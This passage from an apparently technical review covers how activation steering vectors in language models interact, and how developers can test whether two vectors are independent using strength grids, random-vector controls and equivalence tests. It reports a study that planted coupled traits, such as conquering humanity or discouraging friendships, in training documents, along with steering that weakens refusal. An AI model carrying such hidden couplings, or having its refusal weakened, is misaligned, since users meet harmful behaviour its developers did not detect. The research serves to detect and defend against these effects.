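It is hard to tell from SteeringSafety whether two behaviours are linked by their meaning, by the examples used to make the vector or by something the model learned in training. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created such links deliberately. They wrote 1,000 documents about an invented character with two behaviours and trained a model on them together with ordinary web text. One character loves owls and acacia trees. Another is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. The third, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships.

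After reading the documents, the models showed almost no sign of either behaviour. Fine-tuning them afterwards on examples of only one behaviour per pair made the second appear in 23% to 93% of answers. Models given the same fine-tuning without the documents did not show the second behaviour. Fine-tuning on a similar but different behaviour, such as an interest in chemistry, brought out the second behaviour, such as the conquest of humanity, in at most 10% of answers.

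Steering had the same effect as fine-tuning. The researchers computed a vector for the first behaviour, added it to a Qwen model that had read the documents, and tried many layers and strengths. The second behaviour appeared in up to 60% of answers for the tree-lover, 90% for the conqueror and 70% for Ducky. It did not appear in the model that had not read the documents.

Removing the component shared by the two vectors left the coupling largely intact, although the most effective layers and strengths shifted. To test whether this overlap explained the coupling, Hahm and colleagues computed a vector for the second behaviour and subtracted the first vector's projection onto it from the first vector. At its best setting, the new vector still produced the first behaviour in every answer. It also still produced the second in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of answers. All the rates are multiples of 10%,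 which suggests ten test questions with one answer each, so a change of 10 points could come from a single answer and is too small to interpret.

This fits the earlier formula, in which a cross-effect depends on the other behaviour's gradient, not its steering vector. It also fits the idea behind the experiment that strengthening one trait can evoke a whole character, including its other traits. The later layers could then produce the second behaviour from a cue that doesn't resemble it. Other explanations are possible, because a behaviour can have many working vectors and the researchers removed only one.

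Two behaviours can also become coupled when no document mentions both. In one case, one set of documents linked Ducky's style to discouraging friendships, and another linked discouraging friendships to recommending whisky. A model fine-tuned only on the style recommended whisky in 64% of answers. In the other two cases, the indirectly linked behaviour appeared in 71% and 100% of answers. A developer who searched the training data for texts that pair two safety behaviours could therefore miss the source of a cross-effect.

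Training a model to unlearn the second behaviour did prevent it from emerging, but only because the researchers already knew what to remove.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

For refusal, removing the overlap seems to work better. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, compared vectors for a range of behaviours with the refusal direction in six models. Vectors weakened refusal if they pointed against the refusal direction and strengthened it if they pointed along it. Steering towards sycophancy generally weakened refusal. In the setting with the clearest pattern, the cosine similarity between a vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vector's effect on refusal in five models, but almost none in the smallest. Removing each vector's component along the refusal direction reduced its effect on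 refusal.

One possible reason for the difference from Hahm and colleagues' experiment is that a single direction controls refusal unusually strongly. If the removed direction is also close to the gradient of the behaviour, removing it addresses the cause of the cross-effect. This may not be true of other behaviours.

Even for refusal, the evidence conflicts. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, since both studies included Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts also differed. Li and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests, whereas only one of Ong and colleagues' six groups of prompts dealt with borderline requests, and refusal had little opportunity to change in the other five. Li and colleagues also had so few vectors (their statistics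 imply about nine per model) that a handful that happen to fit can produce a strong correlation. A developer can reasonably treat a large overlap with the refusal direction as a warning, but a small overlap doesn't establish that a vector will leave refusal unchanged.

### Separable and coupled pairs

The table compares five cases, including Ogasawara and colleagues' experiment with sycophancy and warmth. Cross-effects are in percentage points, but they come from different tests and steering strengths, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

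| Steered behaviour | Affected behaviour | Cross-effect | Were the two varied independently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Agreement | 0–8 | Yes, in the examples for the vectors |
| Either kind of agreement | The other kind, or praise | 0–2 | Yes, in the examples for the vectors |
| Against sycophancy | Warmth | 35 | No, warm but non-sycophantic answers were rare |
| Suppressing refusal | Social behaviours | 13 on average | No |
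| A character's first trait | Its second trait | 60–90 at most | No, the training documents paired them |

Vectors built from balanced examples have had small cross-effects, as the arithmetic of difference-of-means vectors predicts. A developer can correct a confounded vector by collecting better examples. But if a model is trained on documents that pair two behaviours, the model itself learns the link, and correcting the vector may not remove it. Only Hahm and colleagues changed the data while holding the other conditions fixed, and they used invented characters. No study has built vectors for the same two safety behaviours from both balanced and unbalanced examples, in the same model and at matched strengths. Nobody therefore knows how much of the difference between the second and third rows comes from the examples.

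Shared meaning alone doesn't reliably predict whether steering one behaviour will affect another. A liking for owls and a liking for acacia trees are unrelated, yet the two became coupled. A model can also represent sycophantic and genuine agreement along different directions, even when the words are identical. Shared meaning may still explain why suppressing refusal affects social behaviours so much, since going along with a harmful request or a mistaken opinion is a form of compliance. SteeringSafety can't separate this explanation from superposition or from confounds in the examples.

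Side effects also depend on the steering method, since PCA and CAA had opposite side effects in Llama. The filter limited how much each method could change ordinary answers, but it did not equalise their effects on hallucination. Some of the apparent differences between methods may therefore come from how strongly each one steered the model.

Steering towards the same goal can have different side effects in different models. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest entanglement in SteeringSafety and the largest cross-effects in Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments, which may reflect something about that model or may be a coincidence. A model's default behaviour could also matter. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that traits interfered destructively only when steering could readily change both.

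Two concepts can also look separable because nobody measured the behaviours that steering affected. Vennemeyer and colleagues scored three behaviours, while SteeringSafety covers 18 datasets and Ong and colleagues scored 67 behaviours. The sycophancy vectors from Vennemeyer and colleagues may well affect refusal or hallucination. SteeringSafety shows how steering against hallucination changes social behaviours, including sycophancy, but it never steers sycophancy, so it does not show how steering sycophancy affects hallucination.

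## How to test a given pair of interventions

A developer who wants to know whether a sycophancy vector and a hallucination vector are independent has to test the pair, because side effects differ between models, steering methods and prompts. The procedure below takes most of its parts from studies that each used only some of them, and it is not an established protocol. It starts from the requirement that neither vector should change the behaviour the other targets at any working strength.

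1. Fix the two behaviour scores, the prompts and the largest change that would be acceptable.
2. Confirm that each vector changes its own behaviour.
3. Measure both scores, and coherence, over a grid of strengths that includes zero.
4. Repeat the important settings with random vectors of the same length.
5. Swap the order of the edits if they do not commute.
6. Run an equivalence test on new prompts at the strengths intended for use.

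### Scores and prompts

A score can reveal a side effect only if steering can change it. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct against sycophancy and tested each topic twice, with the user taking opposite sides. The unsteered model almost never agreed that the Earth is flat, so steering could hardly lower that score, and a test with only false statements would have shown no harm. But agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 20%.

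Prompts that state opposite opinions also help to define sycophancy. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it usually rejected the claim that movies are better. On cats and dogs, it agreed with whichever side the user took. A sycophancy score should count only the second pattern.

The developer needs a set of prompts for each behaviour and should run both sets at every setting. Prompts that can elicit both behaviours in one answer, like the one with the wrong potassium value, should go in a third set that is scored separately. Otherwise a change in the shared behaviour will look like interference.

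### The grid of strengths

The same nominal strength can be mild for one vector and destructive for another. To account for this, Ogasawara and colleagues find an interval around zero for each vector over which the score rises steadily, then rescale it to run from −1 to 1. For power-seeking, the useful interval was roughly −0.6 to 0.5 on the original scale. The developer should choose the interval on one set of prompts and confirm the effect on another, as Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) do when selecting a strength in *AXBENCH*. At the end of the interval, the vector's effect on the behaviour it targets should be several times the largest acceptable side effect. Otherwise, passing the test is only weak evidence that the two interventions are independent.

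Testing each vector at five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1) gives 25 settings. Those with one vector at zero show the effects of the other alone, including its cross-effects. The 16 settings where both are nonzero show whether the vectors interact. Ogasawara and colleagues used a finer grid of 17 by 9, which was practical because they read the score from the model's preference between two answer letters. They considered scoring written answers with a language model so costly that they limited it to one experiment.

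Testing at a single strength takes fewer runs, but the results are harder to interpret. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits, with both vectors at their maximum strength. In 40 pairs, each trait scored more than 20 points lower than it did when steered alone. Two vectors at full strength usually make a larger edit than one, so some of these pairs might have combined well at half strength. Safety behaviours may need particular care, because *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that misaligned behaviours and personality traits peak at a lower level than style does and fade sooner as strength increases.

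Coherence needs a separate score. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of their ratings for concept, instruction and fluency. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5 in any order, so the combined score cannot distinguish a weaker concept from less fluent text. It's better to set a minimum coherence and claim independence only for settings that meet it. In Buchan's experiment, at least 88% of answers were valid at strengths up to 2, but fewer than 68% were valid at strength 4. If each vector meets the minimum alone but the pair does not, the pair fails at that setting, whatever its behaviour scores are.

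### Random vectors and order

Any large enough edit can change behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths, though the intended direction's effect still differed from the random direction's by 18 to 34 points. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that some larger Qwen models drifted noticeably towards English when steered with random vectors of the same length as the real one.

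The developer should replace vector B with random vectors of the same length and measure behaviour A again, with and without vector A. Suppose vector B cancels 15 points of vector A's effect. If the random vectors cancel about 14, the size of the edit is probably the cause, and a lower steering strength may help. If they cancel 2, the problem is specific to B's direction. Both cases still count as failures, because users would get the bad answers either way.

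One random vector is not enough, since its effect may be unusual. Using 19 gives a simple test, because if B were no different from a random vector, it would have the largest effect of the 20 only one time in 20. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* had no such control, so its 40 failures can't be attributed to the particular traits.

Adding two vectors at the same layer gives the same result in either order, so the developer needs to test only one. The developer should test both orders for ablations along directions that are neither parallel nor at right angles, for an ablation combined with an addition along an overlapping direction, and for rotations in overlapping planes. Methods that set an activation's component to a target value also need testing in both orders. If the developer adds the vectors at different layers, swapping the layers creates a new intervention, which needs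 its own test.

### Rates or log-odds

Whether two vectors interact can depend on the scale of the score. Suppose the unsteered log-odds of a sycophantic answer are −3 and each vector adds 2:

| Vectors | Log-odds | Rate of sycophantic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 4.7% |
| A | −1 | 26.9% |
| B | −1 | 26.9% |
| Both | 1 | 73.1% |

In log-odds the effects add exactly, so the interaction is zero. In rates the interaction is 73.1 − 26.9 − 26.9 + 4.7 = 24 percentage points. This comes entirely from converting log-odds to rates, since an increase of 2 in the log-odds raises the rate by 22 points from a start of −3 and by 46 points from a start of −1.

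The rate of sycophantic answers is the natural scale for deciding whether to deploy the pair, because it determines how many users get one. Log-odds are often better for predicting results at unmeasured settings. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found that, except at large strengths, steering shifted the log-odds of a persona's answers in proportion to strength, and that this shift added to the effect of examples in the prompt. A model built on these two rules predicted held-out settings with an average correlation of 0.98. But they combined one vector with examples, not two vectors with each other.

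When both vectors suppress the same behaviour, adding their effects can give an impossible total. If A removes 60% of hallucinations and B removes 50%, the sum is 110%. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026) avoids this problem for drug combinations with a rule called Bliss independence, which multiplies the fractions that remain after each drug. Here, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the hallucinations would remain, so the expected reduction is 80%.

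A developer can report results on two scales if they choose the main one at the start. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) does this for sales cues shown to an AI shopper. The interaction between social proof and authority was 2.7 percentage points on its price scale and 0.19 in log-odds, and both intervals included zero.

A test of strict independence gives the same result in percentage points and in log-odds. In the table, B fails on both scales because it raises sycophancy on its own. But a practical test has to allow some small change, and what counts as small depends on the scale. Rises from 50% to 55% and from 5% to 10% are both five points, but the first is 0.2 in log-odds and the second is 0.75. The second also doubles the number of users who get the bad answer.

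### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference, and with few enough prompts it will almost never reject that assumption, so a pair of interventions can pass just because the experiment was small. An equivalence test assumes the difference is at least a stated margin $\delta$, and the pair passes only if the data rule that out.

The standard equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one against a difference of $\delta$ or more and one against a difference of $-\delta$ or less. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) shows that running both at the 5% level is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

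In Ogasawara and colleagues' results for sycophancy and warmth, the interaction was 6.0 points for sycophancy and −1.0 for warmth. If each score comes from about 200 independent answers, the 90% intervals are roughly −4 to 16 and −12 to 10. Both include zero, so neither interaction is significant. But both also extend outside the range −5 to 5, so the data don't establish that the interactions are small. Matching the answers question by question might narrow the intervals. The pair fails the test for independence anyway, because steering against sycophancy lowered warmth by 35 points.

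The developer has to base the margin on the consequences of a change and state it before seeing the results. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found no numerical margin stated in advance for any of them.

Scoring errors make a false pass more likely. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of sycophantic answers and 10% of the others. A true rate of $p$ then appears as $0.1 + 0.8p$, which shrinks every difference by a fifth. A true interaction of 6 points would appear as 4.8 and fall within a 5-point margin. The developer should check the judge against human labels and shrink the margin by the same fraction as the differences.

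### How many answers the test needs

The interaction combines four scores. If each is a rate near $p$, from $n$ independent answers, the variance of the interaction is $4p(1-p)/n$. Adapting Knopov and Shvai's formula for two groups gives

$$n \ge \frac{4p(1-p)\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.645 sets the 5% level. The 1.282 allows a 10% chance of failing the test at each margin, which gives 80% power when the true interaction is zero. With $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 3,427 answers for each of the four settings.

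| Quantity tested | Rates near | Margin | Answers per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 50% | 5 points | 3,400 |
| Interaction, if the true value is 2 points | 50% | 5 points | 6,900 |
| Change in A's score when B is added | 50% | 5 points | 1,700 |
| Interaction | 5% | 5 points | 650 |
| Interaction | 5% | 1 point | 16,300 |

The third row is the behavioural requirement, which compares two settings instead of four. The developer must check it with vector A off and with A at each strength intended for use. Because every comparison must pass, the risk of a false pass stays at 5% without correction, but the chance of passing when the requirement is met falls. Four independent comparisons with 80% power each would all pass only 41% of the time, so it makes sense to explore the full grid with a few hundred prompts and save the large samples for a handful of settings.

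### What pairing by prompt saves

These numbers assume different prompts in every setting. If the developer uses the same prompts throughout, much of the variation between easy and hard prompts cancels. For each prompt $i$, with 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 for any other, compute

$$d_i = x_{AB,i} - x_{A,i} - x_{B,i} + x_{0,i},$$

and average over prompts. The variance of $d_i$ replaces $4p(1-p)$ in the formula. Suppose $d_i$ is zero for 76% of prompts, 1 for 12% and −1 for 12%. Its variance is 0.24, and the requirement falls from 3,400 prompts to about 820.

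In Singh's 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, pairing reduced the number of items needed by a factor of 4.2 overall, and by factors of 2.3 to 14.7 on individual benchmarks. With pairing, the number of items needed depends on how often the two models disagree on an item, not on the difficulty of the benchmark. Steering may change more answers than compression does, in which case pairing would help less. Singh's absolute item counts are also too low for the stated 80% power. They were calculated with 0.84 where the formula above has 1.282, which gives about 60% power when there is no true difference.

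A pilot run can estimate the variance of $d_i$. Knopov and Shvai recommend using the upper end of the variance's confidence interval in the formula, because the point estimate often leads to a sample that is too small. If the model samples its answers at random, pairing cannot remove the resulting variation, but averaging several answers per prompt reduces it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes the number of answers per question in its sample-size formula for this reason. A hundred answers to each of 34 prompts still cannot replace 3,400 prompts, because they provide little information about how the vectors behave on other questions.

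Pairing results by prompt also reveals changes that don't show up in an average. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these the two models differed on individual items. A developer should report how many prompts had results that changed in each direction, and how many change when the developer runs the same setting twice.

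### The RAVEL benchmark and other measures

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the single-vector question by testing whether an edit changes one fact that a model associates with a city, person or object and leaves the other facts alone. For example, the benchmark runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces one feature of its activations with the value that feature has in a sentence about Tokyo. If the feature encodes only the continent, the model should answer "Asia" but still say that people in Paris speak French.

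Let $E$ be the original entity (Paris), $E'$ the other one (Tokyo), and $A_E$ the correct value of attribute $A$ for $E$. If there are $k$ attributes and $\hat y$ is the model's answer after the edit, the scores are

$$\text{Cause}(A) = \Pr\big(\hat y = A_{E'} \text{ when asked for } A\big),$$

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A} \Pr\big(\hat y = A^*_E \text{ when asked for } A^*\big),$$

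$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\big].$$

The Cause and Iso scores are always worth reading separately, because very different failures can have the same average. The benchmark generally uses prompts that the unedited model answers correctly, so an edit with no effect scores 0 for Cause and 1 for Iso, an average of 0.5. An edit that turns Paris into Tokyo completely scores 1 for Cause and 0 for Iso when all the cities' attributes differ, which also averages 0.5. Huang and colleagues warn that a perfect score may be impossible because a model may not represent two attributes separately. Some attributes also depend on each other by definition. For example, a city's country determines its continent. *SAEBench* (2025) uses the same pair of scores to evaluate sparse autoencoders.

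RAVEL uses questions with known answers and edits one attribute at a time. It would also test interactions between edits if it changed a city's country to Tokyo's and its language to Cairo's in the same run. The table compares RAVEL with other measures.

| Measure | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Linear symmetry-based metric of Tonnaer and colleagues | The group, its factors and the transformation behind every input | Behaviour |
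| Representational independence of Wollschläger and colleagues | Two directions and the activations at every layer | Behaviour, and edits other than ablation |
| Effectiveness and entanglement in SteeringSafety | One vector and scores for many behaviours | Interactions, and whether a change was good or bad |
| Side effect as a share of the main effect, from Feng and colleagues | One vector and two scores | Interactions; also misleading when a score is near its limit |
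| Cause and Iso, from Huang and colleagues | Attributes with known correct answers | Interactions |
| Three types of pair in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* | Each vector alone and both together | The difference between cross-effect and interaction |
| Sensitivity, from Ogasawara and colleagues | A full grid of strengths | The direction of a change, and whether it is a cross-effect or an interaction |
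| Equivalence tests on the grid | A full grid, a margin and thousands of answers | Behaviours that nobody scored |

Sensitivity comes closest to the behavioural requirement, but it is a standard deviation, so random variation in the scores pushes it above zero even when the vectors are independent. An equivalence test could use the same data without any new runs.

### What a pass covers

A pass applies only to the model, pair of vectors, prompts, strengths and behaviours tested. Fine-tuning the model or recomputing a vector requires a new test. A pair can also pass despite a real side effect, such as one of 3 points when the margin is 5 points, and several such effects can add up when a developer uses many vectors.

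The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of concepts. The 67 behaviours that Ong and colleagues studied make 2,211 pairs. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, testing one trait at 30 combinations of layer and strength took nearly ten hours on one graphics processor for the smaller model. If each pair took that long, testing all 2,211 would take more than 20,000 hours, and the large samples would add to this.

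Measuring each vector alone on every behaviour takes only one set of runs per vector and rules out every pair with a large cross-effect. The developer then needs to run the joint test only on the remaining pairs that users might combine. If users can switch on three vectors at once, the developer also needs to test those triples, because three vectors can interact even when every pair passes.
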